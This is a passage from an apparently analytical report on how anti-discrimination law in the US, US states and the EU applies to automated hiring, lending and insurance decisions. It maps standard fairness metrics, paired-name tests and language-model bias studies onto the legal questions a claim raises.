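Mortgage borrowers are in a better position because the Fair Housing Act applies to home loans as well as to renting and buying, and the Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* that the Act covers disparate impact. The federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own disparate-impact regulation, but an agency cannot repeal the Court's interpretation of the Act. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* therefore advises lenders to focus more on disparate treatment and proxies while continuing disparate-impact analysis.

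#### The Justice Department's opinion and the EEOC guidelines

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines, a selection procedure with an adverse impact is discriminatory unless the employer has validated it. To validate a procedure, the employer must show, usually with a formal study, that it predicts job performance, reproduces important parts of the job or measures a characteristic the job needs.

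On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department published the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), which concludes that the guidelines are unconstitutional. The office, which advises the executive branch on the law, accepts that Title VII allows disparate-impact claims but would make them much harder to win at each step:

- The claimant must identify the particular practice and show that it, and not some outside factor or another practice, caused the disparity. She must allege facts to support this before she has seen the employer's evidence.
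- The employer can establish business necessity by showing that the practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and high school diplomas are presumptively job-related.
- The claimant's alternative must work just as well, taking account of cost. If its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer wins.

On this reading, the employer in the worked example might only need to explain why the system's inputs plausibly relate to the job, without showing that its scores predict performance.

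The opinion guides federal agencies, but Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes that it lacks the force of law. The firm expects employers' lawyers to use the opinion's arguments in court. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* likewise says the opinion is "not an obituary". The opinion leaves age discrimination aside, because the Constitution restricts government use of age much less than government use of race.

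Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has proposed rescinding the guidelines and sent the proposal to the White House for review, a step before a final rule. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) has already removed references to them from the federal government's own hiring regulations, but still requires selection methods to be job-related. That change took effect on 31 July 2026, and NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* says it will probably have limited practical effect on private employers.

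Full withdrawal of the guidelines would have a limited effect because, although influential, they were never the source of liability. The EEOC acknowledges in its 2026 regulatory plan that it can make binding rules under Title VII only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting. If the guidelines are withdrawn, the four-fifths rule will lose its official text, but a court will still be able to consider an impact ratio of 0.75 as evidence. A report that uses the phrase "fails the four-fifths rule" should therefore give the version and date of the rule it means.

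### Is the federal change justified?

The main argument for the change concerns employers' incentives. The Office of Legal Counsel reasons that almost every job requirement affects some group more than another, so an employer that fears a lawsuit will watch the racial results of its decisions and adjust them. New Haven did this in *Ricci* when it threw out its promotion exams. The office argues that if federal law pushes employers towards such decisions, the government is causing discrimination that the Constitution forbids it to practise directly. It relies on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court limited a section of the Voting Rights Act to cases with a strong inference of intentional discrimination.

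The guidelines list 34 items of documentation as essential for a study of whether a test predicts performance. The office also thinks most employers cannot understand these requirements, and that the expense discourages them from trying new selection methods. This criticism seems fair, though an agency could simplify its paperwork without lowering the standard of business necessity.

Title VII's disparate-impact provision does not mention intent, which is a problem for the office's view that disparate impact is a way to detect hidden intent. In *Griggs*, Duke Power lost even though the lower courts had found no discriminatory purpose. The office replies that those findings were controversial and that the circumstances suggested a serious risk of intentional discrimination, but the Supreme Court did not rest its decision on any such risk.

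The argument about alternatives is even weaker. The office cites *Wards Cove* to show that an alternative must match the employer's practice in cost. But in the 1991 Act, Congress told courts to apply the law on alternative practices as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before *Wards Cove* was decided. The office also cites a 1988 opinion that made the same point, but only four justices joined that part of it.

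The federal case for disparate-impact claims is stronger in credit. The National Consumer Law Center relies on 50 years of consistent interpretation and on a Senate report that expressly adopted the approach in *Griggs*. But the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has no provision like the one Congress added to Title VII in 1991. Consumer Finance Monitor notes that the Act also lacks the wording about effects that usually supports such claims, and says the Supreme Court may well side with the CFPB.

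Laws that prohibit only intentional discrimination are less effective when automated systems make the decisions. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that such systems can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can explain. In a disparate-impact claim, an analyst can investigate whether the system measures what the job requires. It is much harder to find a motive in a pattern that a model learned from old data.

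The Justice Department considers even a race-neutral change to be intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. An employer that compares two models before launch and picks the one with the better impact ratio could be accused of this. Yet Title VII allows a claimant to win by showing that the employer refused a less discriminatory alternative, which makes little sense if the employer may not consider one. Until courts resolve this conflict, any record of why the developer chose a model should give the job-related reasons as well as the effect on each group.

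### What state law and private suits still require

New Jersey adopted a detailed disparate-impact rule on 15 December 2025. It covers employment, housing, home lending, public accommodations and contracting, and has provisions on automated decision tools. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it on 3 September 2026, arguing that it violates equal protection and conflicts with federal law.

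*Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) summarises the association's objections. The association says the rule lets a claimant use national, state or census figures in place of data on the lender's own applicants, and does not require the claimant to show that the gap is large or statistically meaningful. It also says that in housing and home lending, the business must prove that no less discriminatory alternative existed. This is an opponent's account, but if it is right, a tool for New Jersey needs census data as well as the lender's records, and should not dismiss a gap merely because it is small.

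Under Illinois House Bill 3773, in force since 1 January 2026, an employer violates the state's Human Rights Act if it uses AI in hiring, promotion, discipline or similar decisions in a way that has the effect of discriminating. The employer also may not use postcodes as a proxy for protected traits, and must tell workers that it uses AI for these purposes. The law does not prescribe a metric, but a tool can check directly whether a model takes a postcode as an input.

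A regulator can create a testing duty by enforcing a liability rule. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by the Massachusetts attorney general. The attorney general alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact, and that one model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by using the average loan default rate at each applicant's college. No court decided whether this was unlawful, but the settlement requires Earnest to set up written procedures for testing its models and controlling the risks. Other Massachusetts lenders can take this requirement as a warning.

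#### Can a software vendor be liable?

Title VII mainly regulates employers, so a vendor may argue that it only supplies the software. *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, tests that defence. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says employers using Workday's screening software rejected him for more than 100 jobs.

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed disparate-impact claims against Workday to continue on the theory that it was the employers' agent, because they had delegated to it part of the traditional job of rejecting or advancing applicants. She did not accept that Workday was an employment agency. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over can join.

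Neither ruling decides whether the software discriminates, but they mean that a vendor may have to produce evidence about its system across many employers. A vendor should therefore be able to calculate results for each client and for all clients together, because a disparity too small to detect at one employer may be obvious in the combined data. The collective claim concerns age, which the Justice Department left out of its opinion.

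### Colorado's prescribed calculation for insurers

A 2021 Colorado statute prohibits insurers from using outside consumer data (such as shopping habits or education records), or models built on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate. The state's Division of Insurance adopted a governance regulation that has applied to life insurers since November 2023 and was extended to private car and health insurers in 2025. The regulation requires insurers to test for unfair discrimination and document their methods, results and corrections, but lets them choose the test.

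In September 2023 the division published a draft that would have removed that choice for life insurance underwriting. The insurer would work through the following steps:

1. Estimate each applicant's race or ethnicity from name and address, since insurers rarely ask for it.
2. Compare approval rates for Black, Hispanic, and Asian and Pacific Islander applicants with the rate for white applicants, using a logistic regression. This is a statistical model that estimates how the odds of approval differ between groups after allowing for a short list of permitted factors, such as age and tobacco use.
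3. Compare the premiums of people whom the insurer accepted, per $1,000 of cover, using a linear regression.
4. Stop if the differences are not statistically significant, or are below five percentage points for approvals and 5% for premiums.
5. Otherwise, test the outside data variables to find which of them contribute to the difference, and correct any unfair discrimination.

In simplified form, the approval model is

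log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + b × group + c × permitted factors

where *p* is the chance of approval. If *b* is zero, applicants from the two groups with the same permitted factors have the same estimated chance.

The five-point threshold can lead to a different result from the four-fifths rule. Suppose an insurer approves 90% of white applicants and 84% of Black applicants, and the gap is statistically significant and does not change after the adjustments. The impact ratio is 0.93, above 0.8, but the six-point gap would require further testing. If the rates were 4% and 3%, the ratio would be 0.75, below 0.8, but the one-point gap would not require further testing. Life insurers accept most applicants, so the Colorado threshold is the stricter of the two in practice.

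The list of permitted factors is just as important, because it would prevent an insurer from making a gap disappear by adding a factor of its own choosing. Colorado's draft would therefore settle in advance the kind of dispute over controls that arose in *CHEZ*. The software should lock the list when it runs the official test and report any extra analysis separately. It should also label the result as based on a draft, because a regulator can change the thresholds or the permitted factors before adopting a final version.

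### Rules that require a process

California's employment regulations on automated decision systems, in force since 1 October 2025, give employers a strong reason to test for bias but don't require it. In a discrimination case, evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, is relevant to both the claim and the defence. A court or agency can consider the "quality, efficacy, recency, and scope" of the testing, its results and how the employer responded. A single test from three years ago may hurt an employer's defence if the employer ignored a bad result. Employers must also keep records of automated decisions for four years.

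The EU AI Act imposes some duties on providers and others on deployers. Four articles are especially relevant to high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring, life and health insurance, and public benefits.

Article 9 requires the provider to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and repeat this process throughout the system's life. The provider must also test the system against metrics and thresholds that it defined before testing. The Act does not specify the metrics, so a provider could choose equal true positive rates and ignore the impact ratio. A fairness tool can help to prove that the provider did not make these choices after seeing the results, by recording when someone set each threshold and preventing unrecorded changes.

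Under Article 10, the provider has to examine its training, validation and testing data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The data must be sufficiently representative of the people on whom customers will use the system. A tool should therefore compare the make-up of the data with that population, and keep the comparison alongside the name of whoever approved it. (A separate provision, Article 4a, governs the use of sensitive data for this work, and other articles govern technical documentation.)

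Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep any logs they control for at least six months. Deployers that control the input data must also make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative. Six months is short by the standards of discrimination litigation, and an employer that also hires in California would need to keep its decision records much longer.

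Article 27 also requires certain deployers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must describe who is likely to be affected, what harm could result, how people will oversee the system and what they will do if something goes wrong. An ordinary private employer using a hiring tool does not have this duty, although the tool is high-risk and its provider must comply with Articles 9 and 10.

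These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which are those used for the listed purposes and not built into a regulated product such as a medical device. The delay does not affect the EU's equality directives. An applicant can already claim indirect discrimination, and the employer may have to justify the system without the documents that the AI Act will require from its provider.

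Process rules can disappear quickly, as one did in Colorado. The state's AI Act of 2024 would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and deployers to carry out impact assessments. The legislature postponed the Act and then, in 2026, replaced it with Senate Bill 26-189 before it had applied to anyone. The new law is narrower and focuses on telling people about automated decisions and explaining adverse ones. A company that had bought software to produce the old impact assessments would have no use for the assessment form, but it could still use the underlying tests because Colorado's ordinary discrimination law remains.

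### Why the software needs a dated rule library

Changes like these make a single "legal compliance" setting unsafe. A tool should instead have a library of rules by jurisdiction and sector, with the dates on which each version started and stopped applying. The date of the decision then determines which analysis the tool runs, as in these examples:

| Decision | Rule on that date | Analysis to run |
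|---|---|---|
| Lender refuses a credit card, 1 June 2026 | Regulation B includes the effects test | Disparity, business justification and alternatives |
| Lender refuses a credit card, 1 September 2026 | Regulation B covers disparate treatment and intentional proxies | Paired applications and a review of inputs; disparate impact where state law requires it |
| Lender refuses a mortgage, 1 September 2026 | Regulation B as above; Fair Housing Act also applies | The same, plus disparate impact and its cause |
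| Illinois employer rejects an applicant using AI, 1 February 2026 | Title VII; House Bill 3773 | Disparate impact by stage, use of postcodes, and notice to applicants |
| German employer rejects an applicant, 1 September 2026 | EU and German equality law; AI Act duties for high-risk hiring systems not yet applicable | Direct and indirect discrimination |

Old rules remain important because borrowers generally have five years to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A lender could be defending a June 2026 decision in 2031. To rerun the analysis, it will need the original data, the model version and cut-off used at the time, and the old rule.

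A court can also change the law retroactively. If the judge in Washington sets aside the CFPB's rule, the effects test may again apply to decisions made while the rule was in force. The Act protects a lender that conformed in good faith to an official rule, even if a court later finds the rule invalid, but it is unclear how far this protects a lender that simply stopped testing. The library should therefore record each rule's status, such as draft, in force, under challenge or invalid, and the date of each change. An auditor could then see both what the law required on the day of a decision and what the lender had reason to believe it required.

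## Do the standard fairness metrics match any legal test?

A rule library can identify the legal test that applies to a decision, but a compliance officer still has to choose statistics that help show whether it is met. None of the standard fairness metrics is a legal test for unlawful discrimination, but several are useful evidence at one step of a claim.

### Where each metric fits in a claim

Demographic parity, meaning equal selection rates, comes closest to a legal test, because claims of disparate impact or indirect discrimination usually begin with a gap in those rates. But the law does not require the rates to be equal. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, note that European courts do not expect perfect parity, and that the courts also consider how many people a system affects and how badly it could harm each of them.

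A gap in rates may not count as a disadvantage under EU law. In *YS v NK*, the applicant argued that a cut to certain large pensions put older men at a particular disadvantage. The Advocate General, who advises the Court of Justice, replied that any greater effect on men probably arose because men still earn more on average and hold more management posts. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2023) takes this to mean that a gap matters more when it reinforces an existing inequality. A fairness tool would miss this distinction because it would report the same number whichever sex was worse off.

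Equal rates also do not show whether one group's rate was raised or the other's was lowered. In the worked example, the employer could raise the impact ratio from 0.75 to 1 by recommending 75 fewer people from group A, which would help nobody in group B. Weerts and colleagues point out that some fairness algorithms lower rates in this way, although the Court of Justice has told employers to extend a benefit to the disadvantaged group instead of withdrawing it from everyone.

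An employer could cite equal true positive rates to argue that the claimant should have compared only qualified people. The strength of this argument depends on how well the employer defines "qualified".

True positive rates can also help a claimant, especially when a product works badly for some of its users. In 2022 a Dutch student complained that her university's exam-monitoring software often failed to recognise her face, apparently because of her dark skin. Weerts and colleagues report that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights gave an interim judgment in her favour. It accepted her experience, together with research on the unequal performance of face recognition, as prima facie evidence of indirect race discrimination, without requiring error rates for the university's own software. The university then had to prove that it had not broken the law.

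Equalised odds also requires equal false positive rates, and no test in the previous sections requires both rates to be equal. A false positive rate is most useful when a false positive does harm. The Dutch tax administration, for example, scored childcare benefit applications for risk, used Dutch citizenship as one of the factors, and wrongly accused parents of fraud for years. A claimant in such a case would want to know what share of innocent families the system flagged in each group. In hiring, a claimant from group B could cite group A's higher false positive rate as evidence of leniency, but the different shares of qualified applicants in the two groups are enough to produce that gap.

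Calibration is mainly relevant to justification, because an employer or lender can use it to show that a score predicts equally well for each group. It is a widely accepted standard in educational and psychological testing, according to *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017), and specialists describe a calibrated test as free from "predictive bias". That phrase could mislead a compliance officer, because a prediction can be accurate for every group and still be unlawful.

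### When an accurate prediction is unlawful

An EU directive of 2004 prohibited insurers from charging men and women different premiums because of their sex, but let member states make an exception where relevant and accurate actuarial data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. A Belgian consumer association, Test-Achats, and two individuals challenged Belgium's use of the exception. The Court of Justice declared the exception invalid from 21 December 2012, according to *CJEU*, a case summary from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA).

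In *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2011), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the exception's lack of a time limit was incompatible with the right to equal treatment. It did not find fault with the insurers' statistics. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011) restate the general rule that then applied without exception: insurers' use of sex as an actuarial factor must not produce differences in individuals' premiums and benefits.

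Suppose an insurer covers equal numbers of men and women, men claim €600 a year on average and women €400, and no permitted factor explains the difference. Premiums of €600 for men and €400 for women would pass a calibration check by sex because they match each group's risk, but they are unlawful. A single premium of €500 is lawful but would fail the check, because it undercharges men by €100 and overcharges women by the same amount.

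### Why equalised odds and calibration conflict

A system usually cannot satisfy all the fairness metrics at once, so a developer has to choose between them. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved this in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* for scores between 0 and 1. They combined calibration within each group with a version of equalised odds for scores, which requires qualified people to have the same average score in both groups, and unqualified people to do so too. All these conditions can hold only if the groups have the same proportion of qualified people, called the base rate, or if the system predicts perfectly.

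The reason takes only a little algebra. Let *p* be a group's base rate, *x* the average score of its qualified members and *y* the average score of its unqualified members. Calibrated scores match the share of qualified people at every level, so the average score of the whole group must equal *p*. This gives

p × x + (1 − p) × y = p

and therefore

y = (p ÷ (1 − p)) × (1 − x)

In the worked example, half of group A is qualified, so *y* = 1 − *x*. In group B, 37.5% are qualified, so *y* = 0.6 × (1 − *x*). If qualified people average 0.8 in both groups, unqualified people must average 0.2 in group A and 0.12 in group B. The two values of *y* are equal only when *x* is 1. Every qualified person then scores 1 and every unqualified person scores 0, so the system never makes a mistake.

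Yes-or-no recommendations have the same problem. To raise group B's false positive rate to group A's 20%, the system would have to recommend 50 unqualified applicants from group B instead of 30. Only 71% of the 170 people it then recommended from group B would be qualified, compared with 80% in group A. A recruiter who noticed this would have reason to trust recommendations of group B applicants less, which is the kind of unequal treatment that calibration is meant to prevent. The impact ratio would rise from 0.75 to 0.85, above the four-fifths line, but only because the system recommended 20 more unqualified people.

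Human decision makers face the same conflict, because the proof applies to scores from any source. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a system can come close to meeting all the conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect.

The best-known dispute of this kind concerned COMPAS, a score that some American courts use to assess a defendant's risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to receive a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova examined the records of 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found support for both claims. Because the recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, the error rates had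 to differ at any cut-off where a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups.

Courts have not had to choose between equalised odds and calibration, partly because of how they handle evidence. Weerts and colleagues observe that the EU's Court of Justice rarely relies on statistics and judges each case in its context. In an American disparate-impact claim, calibration may be part of the employer's justification, but the judge can decide whether this employer has justified this practice without ruling on which statistic every employer should equalise. A legislature or regulator writing a general testing rule must choose between them, because almost no useful system can satisfy both.

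### Do error rates preserve past bias?

Error rates compare a system's predictions with recorded outcomes, which in hiring are often managers' earlier decisions. Wachter and colleagues argue that anyone who compares error rates therefore accepts those decisions as the standard of fairness. They call a metric "bias preserving" if a system that reproduced the recorded outcomes perfectly would always satisfy it. They classify 13 of 20 metrics from a 2018 review as bias preserving, including equal true positive rates, equalised odds and calibration. They call others, including demographic parity and counterfactual fairness, "bias transforming" because a system that reproduced the outcomes perfectly can fail them.

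Suppose the "qualified" column in the worked example records whom managers chose to interview in the past. A system that copied their choices exactly would recommend 300 people from group A and 150 from group B. Its true positive rate and precision would be 100% and its false positive rate zero in both groups, so a tool that checked only these metrics would report no gap, even though the impact ratio would be 0.75. If the managers had undervalued group B, the system would repeat their mistake and these metrics would not reveal it.

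Something similar happened in England in 2020, when the pandemic prevented school-leaving exams and the regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to set grades. Because the algorithm used each school's past results, a strong student at a school with a weak record could get a lower grade than she deserved. This disproportionately affected poorer and ethnic minority students. Wachter and colleagues argue that the algorithm worked as designed, since its purpose was to match the historical pattern.

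Amazon's experimental recruitment tool also learned from history. It marked down CVs that mentioned a women's chess team or a women's college, yet Weerts and colleagues note that it was not necessarily less accurate for women. The company had mostly hired men for technical jobs, and the tool learned from those decisions. (Amazon says it never used the tool.)

Wachter and colleagues go further, arguing that if a company in a field with a history of inequality uses a bias-preserving metric to make decisions, a claimant could establish a prima facie case in the EU by pointing to that history. They add that the company would then struggle to show that the metric was necessary, because a less harmful one was available. This claim is probably too strong, because the claimant has to show that a practice disadvantages her group, and the practice is the scoring system, whatever metric the developers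 used to check it. A history of inequality makes such a disadvantage more likely, but the system's own selection rates are better evidence of it.

One reply to the broader argument is that some recorded outcomes are sound. Whether the student was sitting in front of the camera does not depend on anyone's opinion of her, and whether a borrower repaid a loan is much closer to a fact than a manager's rating is. If a bank turns away reliable borrowers from one group more often than equally reliable borrowers from another, the true positive rates will differ, even if the approval rates are equal.

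Wachter and colleagues accept much of this. They support using both kinds of metric to diagnose problems, and to make decisions where no unjustified historical inequality exists. They also warn that a bank that forced its approval rates equal could lend to people who cannot repay and push some of them into bankruptcy.

Even sound records usually lack outcomes for rejected people, and a bank would have to lend to some applicants at random to fill that gap. A record can also be accurate but irrelevant, like the high school diplomas in *Griggs*. A tool should therefore prompt the user to state who or what produced the outcome column, whose outcomes are missing, and why the outcome matters for the decision.

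### Why software cannot choose the metric

Weerts and colleagues argue that EU discrimination law does not work like a decision tree, with main rules that branch into exceptions, because each branch requires a judgement about the particular case. If they are right, a tool cannot identify the correct metric from a user's answers to a few questions.

A decision tree might start by classifying any system that directly uses a protected trait as direct discrimination. The Dutch benefits system used nationality explicitly, but the country's data protection authority analysed it much like a case of indirect discrimination. The authority reasoned that nationality alone could not determine who was entitled to the benefit, and that the tax administration could have used a less discriminatory factor based on residence status.

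The next branch might cover proxies. EU law treats pregnancy as inseparable from sex, but in *Jyske Finans* the Court of Justice did not treat country of birth as inseparable from ethnic origin. A lender had required an extra identity check from an EU citizen born outside the EU, and the Court held that this was not direct ethnic discrimination.

Choosing a comparator is just as hard to automate. Suppose an employer bans visible religious clothing. If a court compares religious employees with non-religious ones, many of the religious employees lose nothing, which suggests that the rule does not discriminate directly. If it compares employees whose religion requires special clothing with everyone else, the rule harms only that clearly identifiable group, which suggests that it does. The data are the same in both comparisons, so a program cannot use them to work out which one the court will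 choose.

Wachter and colleagues offer a four-question checklist, in effect a small decision tree, for choosing a metric. The second question is whether the system makes decisions in an area "known to have unacceptable historical social inequality". Most of the legal and political argument would be about how to answer that question. The checklist is still useful if the software has a person answer each question and stores the answer with that person's name and reasons.

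### Changing one detail and rerunning the system

In a claim of disparate treatment or direct discrimination, group averages cannot isolate the effect of a protected trait, because the people in the groups differ in other ways. A paired test comes closer by comparing two applications that differ only in the trait or a signal of it, such as the applicant's name.

Counterfactual fairness is a more ambitious version of the same idea. The analyst estimates what would have happened to a person if they had belonged to another group all along, including any effects on schooling or career. A woman who took a career break to look after children might not have taken one if she had been a man. This requires a causal model of how the trait influences everything else in the record, and the opposing side can dispute every causal link in it. A paired test leaves the career break in place and changes only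 the name, so its finding is narrower but much easier to defend.

#### Tests on language models

*Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) reports a simulation of CV screening with 554 CVs, 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, and 80 first names associated with Black women, Black men, white women or white men. The surname was always Williams. Three language models measured how similar each CV was to each job description, and the researchers selected the closest 10%. They ran one test for each model and occupation, 27 in all. The models favoured white-associated names in 85.1% of tests and Black-associated names in 8.6%. They never favoured Black men's names over white men's names.

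These percentages are shares of tests, not of applicants, so a regulator cannot turn them into an impact ratio. A system could favour one group in nearly every test, but only slightly. To reflect the American population, the researchers chose white names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large body of text as the Black men's names, so the results may partly reflect how common a name was.

In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models discriminate when they make decisions about hiring, lending and medical triage. They wrote fictional profiles with no demographic information and presented each one under six different names, which signalled a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman. They collected 7,909 decisions from three Anthropic models and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, prompting the models to decide immediately, after step-by-step reasoning or after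 an imagined panel discussion. Although the title refers to agents, each decision was a single response and the models used no tools.

A language model can give the same application different scores on different runs, so the researchers had to separate the effect of a name from this noise. In an earlier draft, they compared the gap between the highest and lowest of six scores with the gap between two runs of an identical profile, and the first gap was about 2.4 times as large. This comparison was wrong because the highest and lowest of six random scores are usually further apart than two random scores. With normally distributed noise, the first gap would be about 2.25 times as large even if the names had no effect, so almost all of the apparent bias came from this mistake. The final version compares six scores with six scores.

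The researchers also shuffled the group labels within each profile many times to see how often chance alone would order the groups this consistently. Of 34 combinations of model, task and prompt, four showed a statistically significant effect after correction for the number of tests. All four were in hiring, and in each the white men's names had the lowest average, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. In one combination, the model advanced 50% of the profiles with white men's names and 64.6% of those with Black women's names, an impact ratio of 0.77.

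Morla and colleagues describe the benchmark as a screen to use before deployment, not a compliance audit. That caution is right, since each hiring result rests on only 24 fictional profiles. The many results without a significant effect do not show equal treatment, because the hiring test had only about a two-in-three chance of detecting a moderate effect, which they define as half the size of the model's ordinary run-to-run variation. Morla and colleagues recommend at least 36 profiles with three runs of each version. Cost is no obstacle, since 1,080 decisions from the cheapest Anthropic model cost about $2.20.

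The two studies found racial effects in opposite directions, but they do not contradict each other, because they used different models, tasks and names. An employer should not assume either result applies to its own system. The employer needs to test the exact version it uses, with its own prompt and cut-off and with realistic applications.

#### Checking decisions one at a time

Paired testing can also help an auditor decide which past decisions to review. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) describes a tool that takes each decision, replaces the protected traits and any listed proxies with the advantaged group's values, and scores the person again. It flags the case if the outcome changes. Without access to a commercial hiring system, Barach trained a simple model on American census records, treating an income above $50,000 as success in a job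 application. The model's inputs included sex, race and an age category.

The tool flagged 8.0% of the decisions. Only 0.9% of all decisions were rejections that became acceptances, so most of the flagged people would have done worse after the change. An auditor who reviewed the 5% of decisions with the largest score changes would find 55% of the people the tool defines as wrongly rejected, compared with 6% if the auditor chose cases by group membership.

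Barach also reversed every flagged decision. The impact ratio for sex rose from 0.078 to 0.449, still far below 0.8, because education and working hours also differed between men and women. Removing a trait's direct influence could therefore still leave a strong disparate-impact claim. Title VII bans altering test results by race or sex, so an American employer should not automate such reversals.

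The tool's explanations also need checking before anyone uses them as evidence. In one example, a woman's score rose by 38.1 points when the tool changed her traits, but the three reasons it listed accounted for only 21.5 points. The tool calculates the change with the real model but explains it with a simpler one. Barach treats a high bias figure as a sign of possible bias, not proof of it.

#### What does a changed name prove?

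If a tester changes only the name and the results differ consistently by more than the noise, something about the name affected the decision. This is strong evidence, because the employer cannot blame a difference in qualifications. It does not prove that race or sex was the cause, since names also suggest social class, age and where someone grew up. When Morla and colleagues asked two language models about the Hispanic names in their test, one labeled the person foreign-born 70% of the time and the other always did. The test had only five names per group, so one unusual name could distort a group's result. A tester can reduce these problems by using many names and trying other signals, such as membership of a women's sports team.

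An employer might argue that its system penalised names that sounded poor, not names that sounded Black. Even if true, the penalty would still fall mostly on Black applicants, so the claimant could use the same results to support a disparate-impact claim. The employer would then have to explain why a name should affect the score.

Changing the name on an application also does not show anyone's motive. This matters less in the EU, where direct discrimination does not require intent. In an American disparate-treatment case, the employer could say it did not know how the vendor's model reacted to names. That would be harder to say after seeing the test results, and Wachter and colleagues suggest that failing to act on them could itself become evidence of intent. If changing the name does not change the result, the test rules out a detectable effect only for the names, applications and model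 version used.

### Metrics filed under the legal question

Once the user enters the type of claim, the tool should list the legal questions that claim raises and the metrics that help answer each one, with a warning beside each result.

| Legal question | What the tool should show | Warning beside the result |
|---|---|---|
| Does a neutral practice disadvantage a group? | Selection rates and impact ratio | Does not show what caused the gap or whether it is justified. Equal rates may mean that the other group now does worse. |
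| Does the system miss qualified or eligible people in one group more often? | True positive rates | Depends on who decided that people were qualified. Outcomes for rejected people may be missing. |
| Does the system wrongly accuse or flag one group more often? | False positive rates | Different base rates can produce a gap. In hiring, a false positive benefits the applicant. |
| Does the score predict equally well for each group, as part of a justification? | Calibration and precision | An accurate prediction can still be unlawful. The outcome it predicts may be biased or irrelevant. |
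| Did a protected trait, or a signal of it, change the decision? | Paired tests with repeated runs | A name signals more than one trait. The result does not show motive, and no difference on one signal does not rule out others. |
| How might the trait have shaped the person's whole record? | Counterfactual fairness, with the causal model displayed | The result depends on causal assumptions that the other side can dispute. |

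Equalised odds has no row of its own because its two error rates usually matter for different legal reasons, so the tool should report them separately. The tool should also not combine any of these results into an overall fairness score, because an employer could then offset a poor impact ratio with good calibration, even though a court would consider the two at different steps of the claim.

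## When is a statistical difference evidence of discrimination?

Selection rates almost always differ a little between groups, if only because of who happened to apply that month. An impact ratio measures the size of the difference, and a significance test measures how easily chance could have produced it. Neither determines who should be compared with whom, which is often the parties' main dispute.

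### A rule for deciding whom to investigate

The four-fifths rule in the 1978 Uniform Guidelines, which the EEOC now proposes to withdraw, allows for exceptions. Under its text, in the EEOC's *Information on impact* (2010), the enforcement agencies will only "generally" treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller gap can count if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged one group from applying. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small and the gap is not statistically significant, or if a special recruitment drive brought in an unusual pool of minority or female applicants.

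An employer cannot avoid the rule by keeping no records. The agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing data if the employer also has fewer workers from a group than the labour market would suggest.

The EEOC's 1979 commentary, *Questions & Answers*, describes the four-fifths rule as "not intended as a legal definition" but as a way to keep enforcement staff focused on serious discrepancies. The enforcement agencies preferred a ratio to a significance test because even a large real difference at a small employer is often not statistically significant. The choice was sensible because the agencies had a whole economy to monitor and a personnel manager could calculate the ratio by hand.

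When numbers are small, one or two decisions can change the ratio substantially. In one of the commentary's examples, an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants (20%) and 3 of 20 Black applicants (15%), which gives a ratio of 0.75. If the employer had hired one more Black applicant and one fewer white applicant, the Black rate would have been higher. The agencies would not act on this gap alone, but they would if it persisted over time. The system in the worked example also has a ratio of 0.75, but it would take 31 such swaps to reverse the gap.

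The EEOC (2023) later explained how adverse-impact analysis could apply to AI selection tools. The document never had the force of law, and the agency has since removed it from its website.

### How the rule became a pass mark

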